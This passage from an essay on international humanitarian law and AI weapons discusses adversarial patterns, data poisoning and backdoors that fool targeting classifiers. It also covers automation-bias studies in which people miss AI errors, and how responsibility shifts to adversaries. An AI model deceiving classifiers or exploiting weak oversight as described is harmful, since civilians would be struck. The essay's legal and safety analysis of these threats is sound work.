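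Keeping the weapon away from civilians helps most. In an empty desert, a deceived system wastes a missile on a decoy. The commander has to know that the area is empty and will stay empty, so a limit on area also needs a limit on time. Trumbull imagines a drone that searches 100 square miles for a tank over 24 hours and might find it in an open field or in the middle of a city. Hour-old information about where civilians are is much more reliable than day-old information.

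Trumbull notes that the ICRC has proposed legal limits on the duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons. Limits on scale are especially useful against adversarial inputs. Fifty drones that run the same software share the same weakness, so a pattern that deceives one will probably deceive the others. A cap on the number of strikes allowed before someone inspects the results would stop the error from repeating.

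Limits on target type are less effective. A rule that the drone may attack only tanks avoids one legal difficulty, because a tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge may stop being a lawful target once the enemy army no longer uses it. But the rule does not help if the classifier mistakes a van for a tank, as Google's classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle.

Adding a second kind of sensor is more promising. A van whose paint deceives a camera still has the engine noise and heat of a van, so a weapon would be harder to mislead if it attacked only when both its camera and its acoustic or heat sensor identified a target. If each sensor mistook one van in ten for a target, and their errors were independent, both would mistake only one in a hundred. An opponent who knew about both sensors could try to deceive them together, and their errors would then no longer be independent. The weapon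 would also miss more real targets, which is a military disadvantage but not in itself a danger to civilians.

### Whether people catch the machine's errors

Direct human control seems to solve the problem of hidden patterns, because patterns that deceive software usually do not deceive people. An officer with a clear picture of the painted van would recognize it as a van. The ICRC holds in any case that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, although they may take a system's output into account. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

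The largest military study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, found the opposite of what many lawyers fear. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) presents two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also compared willingness to approve strikes, and a person who is wary of all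 the software's targets may still be unable to pick out the wrong ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors more directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

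In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

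The researchers left the harder rounds out of this comparison because one of the three features was hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. A drone operator with a blurred or distant picture is in much the same position. The experiment therefore shows that trained people can resist bad advice when they can check it, but not how they behave when they cannot.

In an Australian experiment, trainee officers seemed to ignore the software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 of them 12 short films each and had them decide whether to fire a simulated remote weapon. Some films carried labels of the kind AI software would add, either right or wrong, and others had none. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference, perhaps because the researchers had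 warned participants that the labels could be wrong. In one set of films, participants made more mistakes when the approaching person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle.

People did much worse when they had little to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight pictures in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall the mark. A robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8%, from 72.1% for first answers overall. The task tested memory rather than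 the reading of drone images, so the numbers do not carry over to real operators, but the result shows that a formal right to overrule a machine can be a weak safeguard.

Medical studies suggest that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified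 radiographers. The mammogram result matters to weapons reviewers because a good record in trials could build the same trust before an opponent starts to interfere.

Differences in how hard the output is to check probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical education paper, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the Israeli experiments, more information made people more willing to accept the software's targets, which helps only when the targets are right.

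People may also not notice that their checking has failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task even though their success in finding defects varied widely. A second checker does not always solve this problem. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who, when given wrong automated cues, followed wrong information more often than crews with paper checklists and talked less with one another before deciding.

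Anna Rosalie Greipl warns in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that users are likely to miss a software error when it matches their own assumptions. Greipl gives the example of software that marks a civilian with a disability as a threat because of the way the person walks. Officers who expect armour on a road could similarly miss the error if software identified a painted van as an armoured vehicle. Greipl doubts that time limits and other restrictions meant to make people examine the output will be enough.

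A reviewer who relies on human approval should specify what the operator must be able to do. The operator needs a picture clear enough to identify the object without the software's label, enough time to study it, and the authority to stop the attack. An operator who sees only a marker on a map can confirm that the software has made a recommendation, but not that the object is a tank.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

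During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, no enemy had deceived it, and people supervised it.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The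 board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very unlikely error could be expected somewhere. The task force called for more operator oversight and control.

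The shootdowns show that Buchan's conditions can be weak in practice, although they do not show that anyone broke Article 57, because the victims were allied airmen rather than civilians. The Patriot was a defensive weapon, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was trained, but they saw a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft itself, and the symbol was wrong. But more human judgment would not always have been safer. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct output from the ship's combat system.

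### What a commander must know

Article 57 obliges commanders to take feasible precautions, and they cannot judge what is feasible without knowing how the weapon fails. Kwik and Van Engers argue that much of IHL presupposes that users can foresee a weapon's behaviour. They conclude that using a fully opaque system, one that offers no way to understand its behaviour, would be inconsistent with a state's obligations. Under the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train users to understand a system's capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

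The recogniser's users need more than a single accuracy figure. They need to know how often the recogniser mistakes each common type of civilian vehicle for a target, and in what light, weather and terrain the testers measured this. They should also know that an opponent may be able to deceive it with markings that look harmless, and that a high confidence score does not rule this out. If a strike hits the wrong object, they need to know whom to tell and whether to stop using the other drones.

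Warnings have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of warned participants reported noticing mistakes in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than knowing which of its answers are wrong, however, and the Australian trainees may have responded to a general warning by ignoring every label. A commander can act on a specific warning, for example that the recogniser confuses refrigerated lorries with missile launchers at dusk, but engineers cannot warn of error patterns that nobody has discovered yet.

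### When no condition is adequate

Supporters of this view can reply that Buchan still allows the reviewer to refuse approval when the strict conditions are technically impossible or prove inadequate. A reviewer could approve the recogniser for use in empty desert but refuse it for towns, unless an operator there can identify every target from a clear picture.

Some conditions may also remove the reason for buying the weapon. Kwik and Van Engers explain that armies automate partly to act faster than people can, and partly because an enemy may jam the link to a remote operator. A drone that needs direct human control at all times loses both advantages. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Officers would need far more time or far more colleagues to study each of those 50 properly, so a reviewer who requires careful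 human approval should expect pressure to relax that requirement.

A reviewer's power to refuse is useful only if the reviewer can recognise that the conditions are inadequate before civilians are harmed. For hidden patterns, the safest approach is to assume that the classifier may be wrong about any object it sees and ask whether the remaining safeguards would still protect civilians. This assumption is stricter than the one applied to a sentry because an opponent who finds a pattern that works can use it repeatedly, which is much harder to do with a sentry. Opponents usually have more to gain by hiding their own vehicles than by having civilian vans attacked, so false positives caused by such patterns may be rare. A reviewer could reasonably give that some weight in open country with little traffic, but should give it much less on a road that civilians use every day.

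## The view that states must protect systems against known interference

A reviewer who relies on conditions of use accepts the vehicle recogniser as delivered and looks for places where its errors will do little harm. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, holds that the state must also work on the system itself. Kwik quotes him as saying that "everything feasible must be done" to try to keep such systems robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make their use indiscriminate.

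The wording makes this duty fairly narrow. It does not cover a weakness that nobody knew about. It also does not cover a pattern that only hides tanks, because overlooking tanks does not make a weapon indiscriminate. A pattern that makes the weapon attack one delivery van is a borderline case, since a single error does not show that the weapon strikes civilian and military objects without distinction. A pattern that works on any van comes much closer to showing this.

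The word "cyber" is an awkward fit for a painted pattern, which reaches the software through the camera without anyone breaking into a computer. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, separates three kinds of countermeasure: data poisoning, attacks that change a system's algorithm, and adversarial inputs, which he compares to camouflage. Boothby's wording therefore fits poisoned data better than a painted van. Kwik applies it to both, which seems right, since the people in the van are in the same danger either way.

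### Where the duty comes from

Boothby finds the duty in two provisions of Additional Protocol I, one stricter than the other. Article 57(1) requires constant care, and a state that has tried everything practicable has a good defence against a claim that it failed to take such care. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, and compliance depends on whether the attacker can direct the weapon at a military objective. The state's efforts would not excuse a weapon that still struck at random.

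Arthur Holland Michel made a similar claim in a 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which Kwik also quotes. In Holland Michel's view, a party that fields an AI system must do what it feasibly can to prevent failures, including "unintended harm resulting from adversarial data issues". This goes further than Boothby's version because it applies even when the harm is too limited to make the weapon indiscriminate, such as when a pattern endangers a single van.

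The duty of constant care supports the same view independently of Boothby. It applies throughout a military operation, so it continues after a reviewer approves the weapon and a commander launches it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations, interprets the duty as requiring commanders to stay aware of the situation in every phase. Kwik also cites Article 58(c), which obliges a party to protect civilians under its control against dangers resulting from military operations. Kwik includes the party's own systems among those dangers when an opponent has compromised them. Kwik concludes from the two provisions that a party must make the system resilient from the start, monitor it, and intervene when it unexpectedly endangers civilians.

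Resilience is the hardest of these to base on the text of Article 57, because engineers build it in long before any operation begins. Kwik told a workshop in April 2026 that lawyers must examine design, training and testing as well as the moment of attack, since those earlier stages largely determine how a system behaves (Centre for International Law, National University of Singapore, *AI Manual Workshop Event Report*, 2026). This is a good reason to extend the duty to development, but it does not show that the states that drafted the article did so.

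Kwik also cites one of the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that a UN group of governmental experts agreed on in 2019. The principle covers the development and acquisition of new weapon systems, which is the relevant stage. However, van de Pol (2021) notes in *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* that the principles are not binding. A state that rejected Boothby's reading would not breach the Protocol by ignoring the principles.

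Article 36 is a firmer basis for the early work. In Kwik's view, the state should ideally check robustness during its weapons review. Commanders may then trust a favourable review, but must watch in the field for signs that the weapon is compromised or that an opponent is trying to deceive it.

### A weakness that nobody can fix

If Boothby's duty requires everything feasible, and a complete fix for the recogniser is not feasible, it is unclear what the state still owes.

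On one reading, a state that cannot guarantee its recogniser's robustness owes nothing more. The law does not require the impossible, so fielding the recogniser is no breach. The definition of "feasible" as practicable or practically possible supports this reading, and Boothby himself asks states to "seek to ensure" robustness rather than to guarantee it. Long practice supports it too. Smoke still defeats laser-guided bombs and jamming still defeats radio links, and nobody argues that armies must stop using either until engineers have fixed the weakness.

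This reading correctly treats robustness as a duty of conduct. If a state has used every practicable method of training and testing, a new pattern that later fools the system does not prove that the state did too little. Without an allowance like this, a duty to protect learned systems would amount to a ban on them.

This reading wrongly treats the lack of a fix as settling whether a state may field the system. An artillery unit that cannot repair a gun's damaged sight does not break the law by leaving it unrepaired, but it still may not fire the gun at the edge of a village as if the sight worked. Article 57 regulates the decision to fire, and the unit can decide not to fire even when engineers cannot repair the sight.

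On the other reading, a state that cannot fix the recogniser must still do what remains possible, which is to monitor it, restrict its use, or withdraw it. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) supports this reading most directly, because it requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack, and a commander can choose another weapon even when nobody can fix this one. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also supports it, as does the duty of constant care, which would mean little if it ended as soon as a technical solution failed.

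Monitoring is the least burdensome of these measures. The deployer could record the image behind each identification, compare it with what the missile hit, and look for patterns in the mistakes. A restriction might rule out using the recogniser on roads that civilians use. Withdrawal is the last resort, for a system that the deployer can neither monitor closely enough nor keep away from civilians.

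This reading also needs a limit. A state can nearly always leave a weapon in storage, so if "feasible" meant only "possible", no weapon with any residual risk could lawfully be used in war. The definition of "feasible" includes military circumstances, although lawyers disagree about how much weight to give them. Automatic withdrawal would also reward deception. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) lists making opponents lose faith in their own system among the military benefits of deceiving it. If withdrawal were automatic, an opponent could take a whole fleet of drones out of use by tricking one of them with a printed pattern into bombing an empty barn.

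The answer should therefore depend on the danger to civilians rather than the number of successful tricks. Wasting ten missiles on decoys in a desert would give the deployer a military reason to withdraw the recogniser, but a single strike on a van in a town would give it a legal reason to suspend use there until it understood what had happened. With that limit, the second reading follows the text of Article 57 more closely, because the article requires feasible precautions and a software repair is only one of them.

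### Whether knowing the type of attack is enough

According to Kwik, the deployer's duty to check that its systems remain reliable covers only attacks that are "foreseeable and identifiable", and the same limit applies to weapons reviews. A reviewer who recklessly approves a model built from unsafely collected data has probably breached the review duty. The case for a breach is much weaker if the state took all reasonable steps to secure its data and a sophisticated opponent still hid a backdoor.

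The recogniser falls between these two cases, because its engineers can foresee the type of attack but not the particular pattern. If the deployer were responsible only for patterns it could foresee and identify in advance, it would almost never be responsible, because a good adversarial input is designed to escape notice. Its duty to the people it endangered would also shrink as opponents got better at hiding the patterns.

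Boothby's wording suggests a different answer, because the duty concerns the "kinds" of interference that the state knows about, and painted patterns are a known kind even when a particular pattern is new. Port operators who handle grain know that its dust can explode, and must plan for an explosion even if they cannot predict what will ignite it. Likewise, the deployer must take the precautions that do not depend on identifying the pattern, such as keeping the weapon away from civilians or having a person look at the target. But it should not be blamed for failing to train the system against a pattern that nobody had seen.

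Knowing the type of interference does not make every harmful result foreseeable, however. Suppose an adversary poisons a system so that it fires more readily, but the deployer will not use it for another month and has not decided where. Kwik considers the harm too abstract for the adversary to foresee, because it depends on the deployer's later choices. The deployer can foresee more because it makes those choices. A deployer that knows patterns can deceive the recogniser and decides to fly it over a busy road knows enough to expect that a deception there could kill civilians.

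Interference can become "identifiable" after a first mistake. If a drone attacks a van and investigators find the markings that caused the error, the deployer can recognise that pattern in future. Kwik's limit then no longer protects a deployer that keeps flying the same software over the same road. It might also fail to protect a deployer that never investigated, although Kwik does not say this explicitly.

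### When the adversary becomes responsible

If an opponent hacks into a drone and flies it into a crowd, the law is fairly simple. Boothby writes that legal responsibility passes to "the persons who have taken and retain control", who also take on the duties of an attacker. But painted patterns and poisoned data let an opponent influence a weapon without fully controlling it. Each side could then accuse the other of being the attacker, and Kwik fears that neither would take the precautions an attack requires.

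A sticker may not count as an attack, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Cyber operations raised the same problem, so most lawyers now look at an operation's effects. The Tallinn Manual treats an operation as an attack if it foreseeably causes death, injury or physical damage. Because the harm must be foreseeable, people do not have to answer for consequences they could not have expected.

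The Oslo Manual deals with interference more directly. Its Rule 45 gives a person who wrests control of a weapon responsibility for its later use, according to the degree and duration of that control. For partial interference, its commentary describes three situations:

- The adversary knowingly or intentionally makes the system direct violence at a target, or a category of targets, of the adversary's choice. The adversary becomes responsible as an attacker.
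- The adversary intends the system to strike civilians or other protected people or objects, or to strike indiscriminately. The adversary again becomes responsible.
- The adversary can foresee that the system will become indiscriminate but does not intend it. The adversary may breach constant care and Article 58(c), but the attacker's duties seem to stay with the deployer.

The commentary adds that when the two sides are still contesting control, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either, which is a problem for the people under attack.

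Boothby's idea of a "parry" explains why an adversary who deflects a weapon might not have an attacker's duties. Someone who parries a blow turns it away from its intended target without choosing where it lands. An adversary who deflects a missile in this way has not taken it over "with a view to using it as his weapon", so the side that fired it is still the attacker. This changes if the adversary effectively decides what, or what category of thing, the weapon will hit.

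Kwik sorts countermeasures by what the adversary wants and knows, which produces five strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Does it count as the adversary's attack, for Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | A poisoned system takes the deployer's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Bags given out at a market make a gun shoot villagers | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | A swarm wastes its shots on barrels, trees or people | Yes, if the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm |
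| False negative | Patches on uniforms make soldiers invisible to the system | No, unless one reads "attack" broadly enough to include serious harm to military capacity |
| Random drop | Interference makes errors of every kind more common | Yes, if the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm |

The Oslo Manual, Boothby and Kwik agree that an adversary who deliberately turns the weapon on a chosen victim takes on the attacker's duties, but they disagree about one who sees that civilians may suffer and does not care. The Oslo Manual leaves the duties with the deployer unless the adversary intends indiscriminate strikes. Boothby bases the decision on whether the adversary wanted to use the weapon. Kwik bases it on what the adversary could foresee, and would transfer the duties even if the adversary only wanted to survive.

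The tests can give different results, as a case from the Second World War shows. British intelligence fed Germany false reports that led its aircraft to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. Boothby's test would probably classify this as a parry. A test based on foreseeability alone could make Britain an attacker, because bombs drawn away from a military target near a city can foreseeably hit civilians. Kwik has a reason to treat learned systems differently, because even a careful deployer often cannot detect an adversarial input before it takes effect, whereas German officers could at least have questioned the reports.

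This disagreement probably affects the most common cases. Researchers find it easier to reduce a system's overall accuracy than to produce one particular error, and an adversary who cannot see the system's output may not know which error it has caused. Most adversaries would therefore use the cruder strategies, for which the tests give different results. The choice of test also affects civilians. If interference does not count as an attack, the adversary must still not flagrantly endanger a crowded street, but it has no duty to assess whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

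Foreseeability also leaves some cases unresolved. Kwik describes an opponent who inserts its own units into a drone swarm to send false messages, with results that neither side could predict. With decision-support software, an officer makes the final choice, so a court might also ask whether the officer reasonably trusted the corrupted advice and whether the adversary could have expected the officer to trust it.

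White points out that data poisoning mostly happens before a conflict, when IHL does not yet bind the poisoner, and that harm in a later war does not bring the earlier act within IHL. Kwik also thinks poisoning is usually too distant from its effects to count as an attack, although a backdoor is more likely to qualify because the adversary chooses when to trigger it. Poisoned data can be impossible to remove completely from a trained model, so the deployer may be left with a second weakness it cannot fix, and whoever created it may not have breached IHL.

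### Why the deployer keeps its own duties

None of these tests releases the deployer from its obligations to civilians, because under Article 51(8) those obligations do not depend on the adversary's conduct. Kwik compares the situation to the use of human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a disproportionate attack and blame the excess deaths on the party that put civilians in the way.

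The deployer's duties depend on which party is the attacker. If the pattern is only a countermeasure, the deployer keeps every duty in Article 57. If the pattern is the adversary's attack, Kwik says that constant care and Article 58 still bind the deployer, which must monitor its system and intervene when it goes wrong. Even then, the deployer should have taken precautions when it chose the weapon and the area before launch, and the adversary's later interference cannot excuse a careless choice.

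An adversary may hide military targets by deceiving a system, for example by making it classify its soldiers as medical staff. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying trust in a protected status. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense. Kwik, White and Dora Velenczei took a broader position in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They consider the ban broken if a system holds its fire because it recognises a medical convoy and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill people, even though no human believed the signal.

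Their practical reason is that the more reliably an army's system respects medical signs, the easier it is for an opponent to exploit, and an army that expected this might program its system to ignore them. Ignoring the signs would make the system more robust against one kind of deception but expose real ambulances to attack. Boothby's duty does not call for this change, because it concerns interference that makes a weapon indiscriminate, and a weapon that ignored medical signs would be closer to being indiscriminate.

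### Handbags that register as rifles near a market

Suppose an army occupies a town and places automated sentry guns around its base, next to the road that leads to a market. The guns fire at people who approach with rifles. An opponent discovers a pattern that the guns' software misidentifies as a rifle, prints it on handbags, and has a stallholder give them away. Shoppers carry the handbags home past the base, and the guns may fire at them. In Kwik's nearly identical example, which uses figurines, the guns had never mistaken a villager for a soldier until that day.

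If the opponent wanted the guns to kill shoppers, it has attacked civilians. Article 51(2) forbids this regardless of any precautions, and the people responsible may have committed a war crime.

The opponent might instead have wanted to keep the guns busy while its soldiers crossed a field on the other side of the base. This would still be an attack under Kwik's test, because anyone who hands out such bags at a market can foresee who will carry them. It would probably also be an attack under the Oslo Manual, since the opponent knowingly chose handbag carriers as the category the guns would hit. For the same reason, the plan does not qualify as a parry. The opponent therefore had to verify that the people in the line of fire were lawful targets, and had to abandon the plan because they were shoppers.

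The tests give different results if the opponent hangs printed sheets along the fence that only make the guns less accurate. Boothby would probably call this a parry. Under the Oslo Manual, the occupying army would keep the attacker's duties unless the opponent intended the fire to be indiscriminate. Under Kwik's test, the opponent would have to take precautions of its own if it could foresee that shoppers would be hit. These might include taking the sheets down on market days or hanging them only where soldiers pass.

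The occupying army has duties even before anyone prints a bag that could deceive its guns. Its reviewer knows that patterns can make a harmless object register as a weapon, and should have asked what would happen if this occurred beside a crowd. The guns' clean record is weak evidence that they would be safe there, because nobody had yet tried to deceive them. The commander could turn the guns away from the road during market hours, or require a soldier to check the camera picture before a gun fires at a person. If the picture was clear, the soldier would see a handbag. Article 58 also requires the army to protect the townspeople from the danger its guns create, because they are under its control.

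The commander of the base may rely on a favourable review until something suggests that the guns are going wrong. The first shot at a shopper is enough, and the commander must then stop the guns, even if they appear to be working normally and report high confidence. Other bases that use the same software near civilians should stop theirs too.

In Kwik's story, the investigators need weeks to discover what the victims had in common. Records would shorten that time. NUS CIL reports that Drexx Laggui argued at the workshop in Singapore that investigators of such killings should examine training data, operational logs and override mechanisms. An army that kept no logs would have made its system's weakness harder to identify, and could hardly use that difficulty as an excuse afterwards.

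Once the investigators have found the pattern, the army can train the software to reject it, but the same type of attack may still work with a new pattern, perhaps on umbrellas. If the army had turned the guns away from the road, had a soldier check each target and stopped at the first sign of error, and a shopper still died, it would have a strong case that it took all feasible precautions. Its case would be much weaker if it had only retrained the software.

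### The manual on AI in warfare

The *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, earlier known as the West Point Manual, may eventually give military lawyers a common position on these disputes. The Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy began drafting it in January 2025 under Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, and expects the work to continue into 2027. NUS CIL lists publication for 2028.

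Watts told the Singapore workshop that vulnerabilities in AI systems are one of four main challenges the project is examining, and Kwik belongs to the drafting team. The manual may still not adopt Kwik's test, because Watts said it will record a range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one. Watts also said the manual will explain existing law without creating any. Like the Oslo and Tallinn manuals, it will not bind states.

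The project appears so far to have published workshop reports and academic articles but no draft rules. In October 2025 two partners held a workshop to support the section on AI-enabled cyber operations, which is a likely place for rules on interference. The Singapore workshop led to a special issue of the *Asia Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law*, announced in NUS CIL's *New Special Issue Published* (2026). Another workshop, held by two partners at the University of Reading in March 2025, led to International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), which includes an article by Kwik on criminal liability for "not knowing the knowable".

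Velenczei's proposal at the Singapore workshop comes closest to a procedure reviewers could use. It concerns weapons that might teach themselves to imitate surrender or medical signs. Reviewers would examine what signals the system can send and whether its training rewards deception. Testers would then try to provoke such imitation, and a human would have to oversee any interaction involving a protected sign.

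## The view that feasibility is a weighing of costs and benefits

Boothby says the state should do everything feasible to protect the vehicle recogniser, but does not say how much time, money or military success it must give up. Wolf proposes that a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost, which is similar to the test of what is "reasonably practicable" in safety law. The benefit is the number of civilians the precaution saves from death or injury. The cost may be a slower operation, more danger to the attacker's own troops, extra analysts, or a smaller chance of hitting the target.

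An attacker must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality whatever the cost, and Wolf applies these standards to software too. If a system wrongly flags an extremely high share of civilians and its operators do not correct the errors, using it may be an indiscriminate attack. Wolf does not specify what share counts as "extremely high".

The proportionality rule also weighs civilian harm against military considerations, but it determines whether an attack may go ahead at all, while Wolf's test determines whether the attacker must take a particular precaution. Suppose a strike on a command post would kill two neighbours, and this would not be excessive. If the neighbours leave for work in an hour and waiting has no disadvantage, the attacker must still wait. Wolf adds that the standard for proportionality does not govern the weighing of precautions. The two sides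 need not be in balance, and the decision-maker only has to judge which prevails. This leaves open how many civilians must be at risk to justify a day's delay.

Proportionality also does little to protect people whom software mistakes for fighters. An attacker estimates the harm to civilians near the target but usually counts a misidentified person as the target, so that person's protection depends mainly on the duty to verify targets.

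### The reported use of Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Wolf illustrates the test with two Israeli systems, without assuming that the press reports about them are true. The main report is an investigation that +972 Magazine published with Local Call in April 2024, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of it.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army approved general use. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people.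 For suspected junior fighters, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds. The Where's Daddy? system alerted them when a marked person entered the family home, and the air force bombed the house.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. In a response to *The Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it is not a list of people forces may attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one.

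*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the two accounts and notes that Israel does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The journalists also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli officer described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and setting a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. But the lecture does not show how carefully analysts checked the results during the war, and officers may have skipped checks that their directives required. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, although the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

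### Precautions at each stage of verification

Wolf divides target verification into stages because an error at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. The duty to do everything feasible therefore applies to every stage.

The first step, legal qualification, is deciding which class of people or objects forces may lawfully attack, such as all members of an armed group's military wing. Lawyers and commanders appear to do this without AI, so the precautions are the same as in any other attack. But the software still has to be trained on the class they approved. One source told the journalists that Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If so, a lawyer who compared the training labels with the approved class could have caught the problem.

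An army may choose between soldiers who meet the target, analysts who study files, and software whose results a person confirms. If the analysts would wrongly flag fewer civilians than the software, choosing them is a precaution, and its drawback is that they process fewer targets. Wolf does not assume that people are always the safer choice.

Targeting software can look for the feature that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, but it more often relies on proxies, which only tend to accompany that feature. A uniform is a strong proxy and frequent changes of phone are a weak one, although many weak proxies can be informative together. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten proxies has a 90% chance of being a fighter, and someone who shows nine may have an 80% chance. The vehicle recogniser relies entirely on proxies, since no arrangement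 of pixels makes a vehicle a military objective. A painted pattern can therefore display the proxy where there is no tank.

The first precaution at this stage is to measure the errors, because otherwise nobody can tell how much any further precaution would help. Halving the errors saves far more civilians when two in ten flagged people are civilians than when one in a hundred is. The army must also choose a threshold. Wolf imagines a system that flags only people who show every proxy, and is right 99% of the time but misses half of the real fighters. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If that is true, the 90% figure from the original sample may no longer have described the people under attack.

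At the classification stage, the software produces its list, and a person accepts or rejects each entry. Developers can reduce malfunctions and look for bias. For example, if most fighters in the training data came from one ethnic group, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. The operator can ask whether the result looks plausible, or can check a feature that the software did not use. The experiments on human checking suggest that the plausibility test will often fail when operators have little to compare the result with, and checking a new feature gives them something to compare. The reported check on the target's sex was of this kind. It took little effort, but it could not reveal that a man was a civilian.

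Soldiers who meet an enemy usually classify and locate the person at the same moment. Software may flag a name weeks before anyone finds the person, so an army has to establish later that the man in the house is the man on the list. Phones are unreliable evidence of this. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. If an army classified 90% of its targets correctly and located 90% of them correctly, and the errors were independent, only 81% of its strikes would be aimed at the right person. The army could require a closer match, such as a recognisable face, but it would then miss some real targets.

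### A worked example

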